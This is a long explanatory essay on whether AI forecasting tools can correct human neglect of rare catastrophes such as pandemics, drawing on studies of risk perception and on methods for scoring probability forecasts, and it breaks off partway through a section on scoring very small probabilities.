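# Can AI forecasting and risk-assessment tools correct human neglect of low-probability catastrophes?

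## What it would take for a tool to correct neglect

A low-probability catastrophe is an event that is unlikely to happen within the period a government or company plans for, but would do very great harm if it did. The usual examples are severe pandemics, large volcanic eruptions, asteroid strikes and the failure of a national power grid. Disaster researchers call them high-impact, low-probability events. *High impact low probability events* (McMillan, Pescaroli and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, describes how institutions tend to handle them: officials may accept that such an event could happen and still put their limited money into milder scenarios that look more likely. Neglect means giving a risk less weight in decisions than its probability and severity together warrant.

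Two kinds of AI tool have raised hopes of correcting this neglect. AI forecasters, built on large language models, estimate the probability of future events. Other systems process large volumes of news, official reports or sensor readings and flag early signs of danger. Software does not face re-election and has not lived through a recent flood, so it may be able to weigh rare disasters more evenly than people do. That hope combines several claims, some of which could be true while others are false.

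### Ten thousand deaths a year

Take two hazards. One reliably kills 2,000 people every year. The other has a 1-in-200 chance each year of killing 2 million people, and in all other years it kills nobody. The expected toll of the rare hazard, meaning its probability multiplied by its deaths, is

2,000,000 × 1/200 = 10,000 deaths a year,

which is five times the toll of the steady one. Yet the chance that the rare hazard strikes at least once in ten years is 1 − (199/200)^10, or about 4.9%. Over a thirty-year career it is still only about 14%. In most decades an official who spent nothing on it will have a clean record, and one who spent heavily will have nothing to show for the money. If a given sum buys as much protection against either hazard, an institution that favours the steady one because its deaths turn up in the statistics every year is neglecting the other.

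Project Syndicate's *Coping with Catastrophic Risks*, a commentary written a year after the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, makes the same calculation for a wave that kills 250,000 people once a century, or an average of 2,500 a year. Sirens, emergency broadcasts and lessons in the warning signs would have cost far less than the average losses. Epidemiologists call this quantity "average annual loss". *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, puts it at 2.5 million deaths a year worldwide for respiratory pandemics, though deaths vary vastly from year to year.

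Small yearly chances also add up faster than people tend to expect. The Center for Global Development estimates a 4.2% chance each year of a respiratory pandemic that kills around 10 million people. That becomes 35% over a decade and 66% over 25 years.

Expected toll, the likelihood of an event multiplied by its impact, is a crude measure. McMillan and colleagues object that it can put a rare catastrophe level with a frequent nuisance, although the catastrophe can do far worse damage and its numbers are far less certain. John Maynard Keynes held that for some events, such as the prospect of a European war, there is no scientific basis for calculating a probability at all. Phillips-Robins (2022), in *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis*, answers that a regulator must still choose whether to act, just as a person at a kerb must choose whether to cross, and either choice implies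 some view of the odds. This seems right, but the implied probability can still be badly wrong. Phillips-Robins also wants agencies to justify in words any policy that rests on tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

What a tool could do also depends on why neglect happens, which is disputed. Madhav and colleagues attribute the slide from panic to neglect partly to missing information. Policymakers have no probabilities for epidemics, so they treat them as random and spend the money elsewhere. If so, a tool that supplies decent probabilities is close to what they need. The Project Syndicate commentary stresses incentives instead. A once-in-a-century disaster will probably not happen during a politician's term, and the politician can work that out. In the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's public lecture *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, Jonathan Wiener described the problem as both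 misperception and mismanagement, and a forecast can address only the misperception.

### Base rates, calibration and the Brier score

A base rate is how often a given kind of event has happened. When Matt Hancock became British health secretary in 2018, his officials told him in a note, reproduced in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 report*, that the chance of a pandemic in any given year was 3%, because the twentieth century had seen three. This method is quick and easy to check, but here it rests on only three events. Madhav and colleagues warn that historical records mislead when they are sparse, when past outbreaks went unreported, or when the underlying danger is growing. They therefore simulate large numbers of possible epidemics, and estimate a 2–3% yearly chance of an event as deadly as COVID-19.

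Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. For example, a weather forecaster is well calibrated at 10% if it rains on about one in ten of the days when they forecast a 10% chance of rain.

Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. In a town where it rains on 30 days in every 100, a forecaster who announces 30% each morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella. The Brier score distinguishes this forecaster from a more informative one. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so lower is better. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the day stays dry and 0.81 if it rains. The forecaster who always gives 30% averages 0.21. A colleague who gives 90% on twenty of the hundred days and 15% on the other eighty,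 and is also perfectly calibrated, averages 0.12. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) introduced the score at the US Weather Bureau, after meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade a forecast. Meteorologists had new outcomes to score every day, whereas a 1-in-200-year event provides almost none.

### Asking a language model for a probability

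A large language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a large amount of text and uses them to produce new text, piece by piece. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build one. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through a network of simple connected units, and an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections whenever the output is wrong. In post-training, they refine the model, for instance by rewarding good answers. Many recent models also generate intermediate reasoning steps before the final answer.

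*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (Dai, Teehan and colleagues, 2026) surveys several ways to get a probability out of such a model. The simplest is to ask for one and record the number in the reply, so "I estimate a 20% chance" becomes 0.2. A researcher with access to the model's internals can instead have it judge a statement true or false and read off the probability it assigns to the word "True". Another method is to ask the same question many times and average the answers. Systems designed for forecasting add other components to the model, such as a news search.

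Dai and colleagues also point out that forecasting differs from most of the questions researchers use to test a model's confidence. An arithmetic problem has a right answer, which an ideal system would give with confidence 1.0. Whether a pandemic occurs next year is partly a matter of chance, so even an ideal forecaster would have to give a probability between 0 and 1, and a single outcome could not show whether that probability was right.

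### Estimating, noticing, ranking

"Predicting disasters" can refer to any of three jobs, and a tool's skill at one is weak evidence of its skill at the others.

A tool might estimate the chance of a specific event. Somebody first has to write a question with a date and a rule for settling it, such as "Will a new respiratory virus kill more than 2 million people in this country before 2037?" The tool then gives a probability, and the Brier score can in principle measure its accuracy.

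A tool that looks for events nobody has named has no forecasting question to start from. Governments call this work horizon scanning, which the Government Office for Science's *A brief guide to Futures thinking and foresight* defines as a systematic examination of information to find threats, emerging issues and opportunities beyond the current parliamentary term. Scanners look for "weak signals", items that look like background noise until someone connects them with something else. Forecasting from past trends is poorly suited to this because it assumes that the world will stay broadly the same, as noted in a UK Government case study on its foresight tools. Scanning is also awkward to grade. A scanner that flags a strange cluster of pneumonia cases has stated no probability, so it can't be scored by squared error, and its users have to weigh the events it missed against the false alarms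 it raised.

The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) shows how one state ranks risks for attention and money. The register has 95 entries, made up of 87 standalone risks and 8 linked scenarios. Each gets a likelihood band and an impact score from 1 to 5, which covers harms ranging from deaths to damage to the international order. For accidents and natural hazards, the likelihood refers to the next five years. A future pandemic is in the 5–25% band with a catastrophic impact, which is consistent with the old figure of 3% a year, or about 14% over five years. The imaginary hazard with a 1-in-200 annual chance would have a five-year chance of about 2.5%, placing it in the 1–5% band. The lowest band covers everything below 0.2%, so a once-in-3,000-years event gets the same likelihood band as a once-in-a-million-years one.

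The impact scores describe a "reasonable worst case", the worst plausible version of a risk after assessors have excluded the highly unlikely extremes. Multiplying likelihood by impact therefore doesn't give an expected toll. For example, the 2018 briefing gave a 3% annual chance of a pandemic of any severity, alongside a worst case of 750,000 deaths. Multiplying the two to get 22,500 deaths a year would treat every pandemic as if it were the worst case.

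A good estimate is also not enough to settle a ranking, which depends on what money can achieve as well. And the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, agreeing with the Royal Academy of Engineering, concluded that planners should give less weight to likelihood, partly because it is so hard to assess with confidence. A more accurate forecaster would weaken that reason, but not the Inquiry's other point that governments should plan for unlikely events too.

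### Five claims and an imagined ministry

For an AI tool to correct neglect in full, five things have to be true:

1. People and institutions underweight rare catastrophes, at least in the cases where they would use the tool.
2. The tool's estimates are better than the ones they replace, whether those come from a committee, a base rate or a hired forecaster.
3. The tool's errors do not run in the same direction as people's errors.
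4. The tool brings up risks that nobody asked about.
5. Its output changes what people decide.

A hypothetical civil protection ministry in a country of 60 million people lists sixty hazards but can fund serious preparation for only ten. One of the sixty is a new respiratory virus with a true 1-in-200 chance each year of killing 2 million people. Officials estimate the chance at 1 in 1,000, which gives an expected toll of 2,000 deaths a year, too low for the virus to be among the ten. The ministry then buys an AI forecaster. If all goes well, the forecaster gives an estimate near 1 in 200, the expected toll rises to about 10,000, and the ministry starts building laboratories.

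If officials instead start from a working figure of 1 in 50, after a bad outbreak in a neighbouring country two years ago, the same accurate estimate cuts the expected toll from 40,000 to 10,000, and the treasury asks for some of its money back. That may well be a fair correction, but the officials' error was alarm, and the tool has reduced the weight they give to a rare catastrophe.

A tool that is worse than the officials might return 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The expected toll would then fall to 400, and the virus would move down the list. The mistake could go uncorrected for decades, because in most decades no catastrophe would occur whichever figure is right.

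A tool with an excellent record can also fail to correct neglect. Suppose a tool beats a ministry's committee on the Brier score across several hundred questions about elections, prices and strikes. On a question about a virus, it gives a probability of 1 in 1,000, the same as the committee's, because it learned from the newspapers and reports that the committee reads, which had barely mentioned such viruses for years. The officials treat the match as confirmation. A less accurate forecaster whose errors were unrelated to the committee's would at least have given them a reason to look again.

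If a virus is missing from the risk register, officials can get good answers to all sixty of their questions and still learn nothing about it. Britain chooses the risks on its register by consulting experts inside and outside government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology*. Those experts missed a risk in this way. The British assessments of 2014, 2016 and 2019 included a scenario in which an influenza pandemic killed at least 750,000 people and another in which an outbreak of a different new disease killed at most 1,000, but none for a pandemic of anything except influenza. Perfect probabilities for those two scenarios would not have alerted officials to a coronavirus pandemic, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry judged had been foreseeable after the SARS and MERS outbreaks.

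Finally, a tool can forecast correctly and still fail to correct neglect if the government does not act on the forecast adequately. The tool could return 1 in 200 for the virus, and the ministry could put the virus at the top of its list but spend the money on flood walls. Britain's risk assessments named pandemic influenza as the country's most significant civil emergency risk from 2005 until the eve of COVID-19. The Inquiry nonetheless found too little connection between risk assessments and plans, and a failure to focus on what testing, tracing and isolation would require. In Northern Ireland, the health department warned in its 2018/2019 risk register that health and social care might be unable to respond to an emergency because of inadequate planning. It took too little action, and the Inquiry was told that the department lacked the resources.

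## When people underweight rare catastrophes and when they overreact

In one version of the ministry's story, officials put the chance of a deadly virus at a fifth of its true value. In another, after an outbreak in a neighbouring country, they put it at four times the true value. Psychologists have found both errors in real people. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether people neglect rare disasters arises because researchers studied people in different situations.

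### Judging by what comes to mind

People guessing how common something is usually have no statistics to hand. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. It often works because common things tend to be easier to recall, but it fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy or hard to recall.

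In one of their tests, they asked 152 people whether K, L, N, R and V each appear more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and a typical text contains about twice as many words with K third as with K first. But people can search their memory far more easily by first letter, and 105 of the 152 said most of the letters were more common in first place. In another version of the test, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

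People have no examples to recall of a catastrophe that has never happened. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that they instead try to imagine a story leading from the present to the event, and treat the event as impossible or very unlikely if no reasonable story comes to mind. This part of their paper was informed speculation, since their experiments dealt with things a researcher can count, such as words. But it fits Robert Kates's 1962 study of flood plains, which found that managers seemed to worry only about losses up to those of the worst recent flood. British risk assessments seem to follow a similar pattern. After SARS and MERS had barely affected Britain, they capped estimated deaths from a new non-influenza disease at 1,000.

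### Forty-one ways to die

The best-known study of how people judge deadly risks is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, by Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978). They asked people recruited through a university newspaper to estimate how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. They told one group, as a reference point, that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 a year. These are some of that group's average estimates, given as geometric means, which limit the effect of a few extreme answers.

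| Cause of death | Actual deaths a year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 |
| Lightning | 107 | 128 |
| Flood | 205 | 863 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

The group overestimated deaths from causes that killed fewer than about 800 people a year and underestimated deaths from those that killed more. This is weak evidence for or against the idea that people neglect rare catastrophes such as pandemics or giant eruptions. The rare dangers in the study were ones like botulism and lightning, which kill a few people in most years. The researchers left out causes whose death toll varies widely from year to year, and that rule would exclude most low-probability catastrophes.

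The estimates also varied among causes that were about equally deadly. Lightning killed slightly more people than tornadoes, but the average estimate for tornadoes was five times higher. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that news coverage explained the differences. They checked 184 days of a local newspaper, which reported no deaths from diabetes and 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides, although suicide was the more common cause of death.

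Textbooks have repeated this explanation for decades, but it has not held up well. Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, searched 816 articles for replications of the study and found two, one German and one Swiss, that had measured both people's estimates and media coverage. The media overreported dramatic deaths in all three countries, but the public's estimates leaned towards dramatic deaths only in the original American data. Together, the three datasets favoured "no difference" by about seven to one. People's estimates instead followed how many deaths of each kind they could recall among their own family, friends and acquaintances.

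Pachur compared the ranking of the causes, so this result doesn't rule out errors in the absolute numbers. But it suggests that people may also neglect catastrophes because they judge a danger partly by whether it has killed anyone they know. They would then give almost no weight to a catastrophe that last struck before they were born, however often it appears in films.

Explaining the error to people did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed a new set of students 19 pairs of causes of death that earlier students had badly misjudged, together with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. Some of the new students also read an account, with worked examples, of how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. Those who read it gave answers closer to the truth than the earlier ones 53.8% of the time, compared with 52.4% for those who did not.

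### Told the odds, or left to find out

Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, is the standard psychological account of how people choose between gambles. According to the theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a "decision weight" instead of its probability. For small probabilities the weight is too large, so a 1% chance influences the choice as if it were more than 1%. This helps explain why the same person might buy both a lottery ticket and insurance.

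The evidence that people overweight rare events came almost entirely from experiments in which researchers told them the odds. Outside the laboratory, people often have to estimate the odds from their own experience, and Hertwig, Barron and colleagues found in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* that this can lead them to underweight rare events instead. In their example, a parent looking up the side effects of a childhood vaccine reads that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure. The doctor can look up the same figure, but has also vaccinated a great many children and probably never seen a seizure result.

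The researchers gave 100 students in Haifa six choices between gambles. Half read a description of each gamble. The other half saw two buttons on a screen, and each click on a button produced one random outcome from the gamble behind it. They could click as often as they liked before choosing which gamble to play for real money.

In one of the choices, the options were

- a certain loss of 3 points, or
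- a 10% chance of losing 32 points and a 90% chance of losing nothing.

The gamble loses 0.1 × 32 = 3.2 points on average, so the certain loss is slightly better, like a cheap insurance policy. Among the 25 students who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss. Among the 25 who learned by clicking, only 28% did. The stakes were only two cents a point, but in all six choices the groups differed in the direction we would expect if people underweight rare events when they learn from experience. Psychologists call this difference the description-experience gap.

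One cause is that a rare event often doesn't appear in a small sample. Students typically clicked each button about seven times, and the chance that a 10% event won't appear in seven clicks is 0.9^7, or about 48%. In this choice, 12 of the 25 students saw the big loss less often than its true rate, and all 12 gambled. Of the 13 who saw it at its true rate or more often, 6 gambled.

Each year of an official's career is like one click. Most officials will retire without seeing a 1-in-200-year event, so personal experience would leave them too relaxed about the virus. The few who do see one would be much too worried, because one event in thirty years is almost seven times the true rate.

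People also give recent experience too much weight. In a study by Hertwig and colleagues, the results from the second half of each student's clicks predicted 75% of final choices, compared with 59% for the first half. Rare events have usually not happened recently, so this alone would make people underweight them. The researchers argue that this could happen even in people who can state the probability correctly.

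That last point is disputed. Fox and Hadar objected in 2006 that the whole gap might come from sampling error, because people who click only a few times see too few rare events and then respond sensibly to what they saw. Barron and Ursino (2013), in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*, argue that people underweight rare events more than sampling error explains. If Fox and Hadar are right, ministry officials who have seen few disasters lack only a decent estimate, which a forecasting tool can supply. But if Barron and Ursino are right, the officials might believe the estimate and still choose as though the danger were smaller.

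### Fear that ignores the odds

People who know the odds sometimes ignore them. In *Probability Neglect*, Sunstein (2002) argues that when a possible outcome arouses strong emotion, people concentrate on how bad it would be and largely stop asking how likely it is. The clearest demonstration is an experiment by Rottenstreich and Hsee, who asked people how much they would pay to avoid an unpleasant study. Some imagined a risk of losing $20 and others a risk of a short, painful electric shock.

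| | 1% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 |

These are median answers. The chance is 99 times greater in the right-hand column, yet people would pay less than one and a half times as much to avoid the shock. At 1%, they would pay far more to avoid the shock than to avoid losing the money, but at 99% they would pay less. Fear increased what people would pay to avoid an unlikely harm and made them less sensitive to its probability.

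Sunstein ran a similar test with a risk closer to those that governments regulate, asking 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk rose tenfold, from one in a million to one in 100,000, the average payment rose by a factor of 2.7 if the question described the cancer plainly and 1.8 if it described the cancer in gruesome detail. This difference was not statistically significant, so the study only weakly supports a role for emotion. More surprisingly, even with the plain description, students at one of America's leading law schools raised their payments far less than tenfold.

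Probability neglect can also make people dismiss a danger altogether. In insurance experiments that Sunstein describes, people would pay little or nothing to cover a risk below some threshold, but much more than the expected loss above it. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seatbelt when told that the chance of dying in an accident was 0.00000025 (one in four million) per trip. Over 40,000 trips, or two a day for about 55 years, that adds up to a 1% chance of death. People seem to sort many risks into "safe" and "unsafe", and a small change in the evidence or a frightening picture can move a risk from one group to the other.

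Overreacting to a rare catastrophe can kill people. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying. ideas42's *The Availability Heuristic* cites an estimate that the extra driving killed 1,600 people, more than half as many as the attacks did.

Zeckhauser and Sunstein (2009), in *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks*, use the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania as an example. A presidential commission expected the leak to cause less than one case of cancer. *The China Syndrome*, a thriller about a near-disaster at a reactor, opened in cinemas the same month as the accident. Zeckhauser and Sunstein say the public reaction stopped the construction of new American nuclear plants for thirty years, and that air pollution from the coal and oil plants built instead did far more damage to health. They probably attribute too much to the accident,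 since rising costs were also hurting the nuclear industry. But they are right that regulators should compare the feared danger with whatever replaces it.

### Wiener's uncommon disasters

Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University, worries about the opposite mistake. In the lecture hosted by the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, he argued that societies mismanage the rarest and largest risks for three reasons. The first is the "unavailability heuristic", because nobody can recall an event that has not happened. The second is mass numbing, in which concern fails to grow in step with the number of victims. The third is underdeterrence, because the threat of a lawsuit or punishment does little to deter people from causing a disaster so large that the courts, or the culprits, might not survive it.

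Arithmetic of Compassion's *Why Do We Ignore Existential Risks?* (2019) argues that people draw on emotional memories to judge danger, and they have no such memories of dangers they have never lived through. The mechanism that produced panic after September 11 therefore leaves people indifferent to these unfamiliar dangers.

Sunstein's and Wiener's accounts are compatible because they apply to different conditions. Sunstein later wrote with Zeckhauser that people tend to take excessive precautions against disasters they can easily bring to mind and to underweight those they can't. Wiener offers a rough way to distinguish the two cases. He says the public is usually more worried than experts about familiar, vivid dangers, while experts are more worried than the public about the rarest catastrophes. This is only a clue, since experts can be wrong and some have built careers on studying a particular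 hazard.

The evidence for Wiener's side is also harder to collect. After a leak, researchers can count the cancers and show that people overreacted. To show that a government is spending too little on a once-in-a-thousand-years eruption, they first have to establish that its annual probability is about one in a thousand. Wiener gives a different reason for acting early. Societies learn to manage ordinary dangers by suffering them and adjusting, but they can't learn this way from a catastrophe that happens once and may leave nobody to adjust. He adds that precautions can create catastrophic risks of their own, so acting early is not enough.

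### Attention follows the last disaster

Insurance purchases show how both errors can occur in the same place, a few years apart. Drawing on work by the psychologist Paul Slovic, Sunstein reports that people on flood plains are far less likely to buy flood insurance when there has been no recent flood. After an earthquake, the share of people with earthquake insurance jumps, then falls steadily as memories fade. Sunstein doesn't give the size of these changes, but their direction is informative because a house on a flood plain is still at risk after a few dry years.

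Some of this behaviour may be sensible. A homeowner who buys insurance after a flood may be responding to evidence that the river is more dangerous than the maps showed. Cancelling the policy five years later is harder to defend if the river has not changed.

A similar change happened much faster when COVID-19 reached the United States. Seventy people there had tested positive by 29 February 2020, and 188,049 had by the end of March. *Learning from the COVID-19 Pandemic to Address Climate Change* (2021) attributes the slow American response partly to availability, since people tend to underestimate a threat when they have had no recent serious loss from it. Once the threat has their attention, they concentrate on its consequences and still give little thought to its likelihood. On this account, probability has little influence on how people judge the risk, either before or after a disaster.

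### When a low weight is reasonable

Sunstein thinks individuals are often sensible to ignore tiny probabilities, because nobody can weigh every one-in-500,000 risk they face, and treating most of them as zero saves a lot of trouble. He thinks a regulator can't do the same, because a one-in-500,000 risk spread over 200 million people means 400 victims.

That reply works best for risks that affect people independently. If 200 million people each face their own small chance of a fatal accident, and the expected toll is about 400 deaths, the actual toll will be close to that. The ministry's virus is different because the deaths in any single year will be nowhere near the expected toll. A government can reasonably object to basing policy on such an average, but that is a poor reason to ignore the virus.

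Critics of expected value have been making related points for three hundred years. In the St. Petersburg paradox, posed by Nicholas Bernoulli, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize starts at $2 and doubles with every extra toss. There is a 1/2 chance of winning $2, a 1/4 chance of $4, a 1/8 chance of $8 and so on, so the expected prize is

(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

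which is infinite. Hardly anyone would pay more than a modest sum to play. The calculation gives most of its weight to prizes so unlikely that a player could toss coins for a lifetime without seeing one.

Expected harm has the same weakness. Suppose an event would kill all 8 billion people on Earth, and we couldn't tell from any historical record whether its yearly chance is one in 10 million or one in 100,000. At the lower probability, its expected toll is 800 deaths a year, well below the steady hazard that kills 2,000. At the higher probability, the expected toll is 80,000, and the event outranks the virus.

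Bernoulli's cousin Daniel answered the paradox by proposing that each extra dollar is worth slightly less to a person than the one before. The same principle gives large losses extra weight. Losing half of one's wealth is more than five times as bad as losing a tenth, which is a good reason to buy insurance even at a price above the expected loss. If societies are similar, so that 2 million deaths at once do more damage than 2 million spread over two centuries, expected deaths understate the case for preparing.

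Unreliable estimates are a better reason for caution. Zeckhauser and Sunstein note that one researcher may put an environmental risk at one in a million and another may put it 100 times higher. Suppose two experts disagree that much about the virus, one putting the risk at 1 in 200 a year and the other at 1 in 20,000, and the ministry has no idea which to trust. Giving each figure equal weight yields a risk of about 1 in 400 and an expected toll of roughly 5,000 deaths a year. That is half the toll implied by the higher estimate, but still more than twice the toll of the steady hazard. Ignorance on its own is therefore a poor reason to treat the risk as zero. Sunstein even allows that when nobody can assign a probability at all, people might do well to concentrate on the worst case.

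Rounding down makes more sense when there is reason to think the estimates are too high. Zeckhauser and Sunstein describe how this can happen when scientists make a cautious assumption at each step of an analysis and the assumptions compound, leaving the final probability far above a best guess. *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks*, an essay on ranking existential risks, describes another cause. A reasonable person who first hears of a possible threat to human survival might give it something like a 10% chance of ending badly by default. Better evidence can then change that figure a lot, but it may never arrive if the hazard is hard to analyse. Some of the hazards that most alarm specialists could be ones that nobody has yet managed to analyse well enough to reassure them. It is sensible for an official to discount these early estimates, but not to discount a probability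 only because it is small or because the last thirty years were quiet.

### Which error, and when

The evidence that people underweight rare catastrophes applies to dangers they have not experienced and have no odds for, and to dangers whose last occurrence is fading from memory. In those cases, a tool would have to raise the weight that officials give the risk. For a virus nobody in the ministry has thought about, it would have to bring the virus to their attention and give a defensible estimate of the risk.

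After a recent disaster or during a scare, people are likely to overestimate the risk. The tool would then need to lower the estimate towards the longer record and show what harm or expense the precautions might cause. Adding a fixed upward correction for human neglect would make this error worse. In both situations, officials would benefit from an estimate that is steadier than their own attention. If the virus has a 1-in-200 chance of appearing this year, it has about the same chance after twenty quiet years or the year after it strikes, unless people have learned something new about it.

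Officials sometimes already have a fair estimate of a risk. British ministers, for example, were told by their staff that the chance of a pandemic was about 3% a year, and a second estimate of 2.8% would correct nothing. Officials may also treat both "1 in 100,000" and "1 in 1,000,000" as simply "safe". Sunstein points to studies in which researchers tried to overcome this with visual aids, or by placing an unfamiliar risk on a scale beside several others. A ministry choosing ten hazards out of sixty may benefit more from a page comparing a pandemic with floods and power cuts than from a more precise probability.

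## How a very small probability can be tested

In the ministry example, officials put the chance of the respiratory virus at 1 in 1,000 a year, and the AI forecaster put it at 1 in 200. Before moving any money, the minister wants to know which figure is closer to the truth. Checking the estimates against how often such a rare event happens would take centuries, so the minister will have to rely largely on indirect evidence.

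### Anna, Ben and a 1% chance

Suppose two people forecast a long series of possible disasters, each with a true chance of 1%. Anna gives 1% every time, while Ben gives 0.1%, an error large enough to drop a hazard from most priority lists.

When a disaster doesn't happen, Anna's Brier score is 0.01² = 0.0001 and Ben's is 0.001² = 0.000001, so Ben does very slightly better. When one does happen, Anna scores 0.9801 and Ben 0.9980, and Anna does better by 0.0179. Averaged over all the questions, Anna's expected advantage is

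(0.01 × 0.017901) − (0.99 × 0.000099) = 0.000081.

Luck easily hides an advantage that small. Anna's lead on a single question averages 0.000081, with a standard deviation of about 0.00179, or 22 times the average. A common minimum for taking a difference seriously is two standard errors, and her lead reaches that only after (2 × 0.00179/0.000081)², or about 1,960, independent questions. After 100 questions, there is still a 37% chance that no disaster has happened and Ben is ahead.

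Most tournaments also mix rare events with ordinary ones. If Anna gives the eventual winner of an election a 60% chance and Ben gives 70%, Ben gains 0.07 on Anna from that question alone. Anna would need about 860 disaster questions to expect to make up the difference. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* describes a real case of scores overstating skill, in which simple algorithms did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that did not happen.

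The logarithmic score penalizes Ben more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, and lower is better. If a disaster occurs, Anna scores −ln(0.01) = 4.61 and Ben scores −ln(0.001) = 6.91. If none occurs, they score 0.010 and 0.001. Anna's expected advantage is now about 0.014 per question, and it reaches two standard errors after about 1,070 questions. A forecaster who gives an event zero probability gets an infinitely bad score if it happens.

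A river agency might collect 2,000 forecasting questions in a single year by asking whether each of 2,000 rivers will have a once-a-century flood. But the questions would be far from independent, because one wet winter could flood hundreds of the rivers. A global pandemic would yield only one question a year, because there is only one world to ask about.

The minister could also test a single estimate without comparing it to another. If the chance of an event is 1% each time, the probability of n results in a row without an event is 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. Rejecting a 1% rate at the usual 5% level therefore takes about 300 questions without a single event. Rejecting a 1-in-200 yearly chance takes 598 quiet years. Thirty quiet years, roughly an official's career, have a 97% probability if the officials are right about the virus and an 86% probability if the AI forecaster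 is right, so they are very weak evidence for the officials' lower figure.

Judging forecasters only on the disasters that happened can favour those who predict disaster too often. A ministry that promotes whoever predicted the last catastrophe, for example, may be promoting someone who predicts one every year. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows this effect in a simulation. It compares a forecaster who used all the available information perfectly with an "extremist" who added a large constant to the same forecasts. Over 10,000 cases, the extremist's average error was 2.51, against 0.64 for the good forecaster. On the largest 5% of outcomes, however, the extremist had the lower average error, 1.16 against 1.35.

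The same habit can lead people to punish good forecasters. In 2012, an Italian court convicted six scientists and an official for not warning the public before the L'Aquila earthquake, which killed 309 people. Italy's supreme court acquitted the scientists three years later.

### Grading a whole range of outcomes

A yes-or-no question about whether a flood will kill "at least 1,000 people" has the same answer whether 1,000 or 4,000 people die. Forecasters can instead give a probability for every possible death toll. The whole forecast can then be graded with the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is the Brier score added up over every threshold.

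To keep the sum short, suppose death tolls come only in round thousands. Anna and Ben agree that there is a 10% chance of at least 1,000 flood deaths. Ben thinks the toll can't exceed 1,000, while Anna thinks half of floods that deadly would kill 4,000. A flood then kills 4,000 people.

| Threshold | Ben's forecast | Anna's forecast | Ben's squared error | Anna's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
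| At least 1,000 deaths | 10% | 10% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| At least 2,000 | 0% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| At least 3,000 | 0% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| At least 4,000 | 0% | 5% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| CRPS (sum) | | | 3.81 | 3.52 |

Anna and Ben tie on the top row alone. CRPS can separate them, but only over many forecasts. In most years nobody dies and Ben's CRPS is a little better, so even if Anna's forecast is exactly right, her lead takes about 300 such forecasts to reach two standard errors.

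A good CRPS doesn't guarantee that a forecast is accurate in the tail, the extreme part of the range where forecasts are rarely tested. The Brier score, the logarithmic score and CRPS are all "proper" scores: forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they really believe. Brehmer and Strokorb proved in 2019 that, for any proper score, a forecast with the wrong tail can have an expected score arbitrarily close to that of the true distribution. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2024), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, show that using several proper scores together doesn't solve the problem. Giving extra weight to extreme outcomes, which Lerch and colleagues had suggested, doesn't solve it either.

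Allen and colleagues therefore check the tail separately. For a high threshold, such as 15 mm of rain in a day, they compare the number of days that exceeded it with the number expected from the forecasts. If the forecast probabilities add up to 50 days and there were 80, the probabilities were too low. They also check how far the rain exceeded the threshold. If the forecasts are right about severity, half of the days above 15 mm should be wetter than the median forecast for such days, and a tenth should fall in the top tenth of the forecast distribution for them. A forecast that passes both checks at ever higher thresholds is "tail calibrated".

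They tried this on 81,548 one-day-ahead forecasts of rain and snow at 112 stations in central Europe. Two statistical methods for correcting the raw forecasts had nearly the same CRPS. The method that scored about 1% better gave far too little probability to extreme rain. The other, which used a distribution designed for extremes, was far more reliable for extreme rain, though it narrowly failed the frequency check at 15 mm. An agency that chose by CRPS would have picked the method that was worse for flood warnings.

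At these stations, more than 15 mm fell on roughly 1 day in 200, which gave the researchers about 400 examples. The ministry's virus, however, is a 1-in-200-year event. Tail calibration is a better way to use a large record of extremes, but the ministry has no such record.

### A score for one in a billion

Another defect of squared error, for anyone worried about neglect, is that it penalizes underestimating a small probability less than overestimating it by the same factor. If the true chance is 1%, a forecast of 10% adds 0.0081 to the expected penalty, while a forecast of 0.1% adds 0.000081. Both forecasts are wrong by a factor of ten, but the overestimate adds a hundred times as much.

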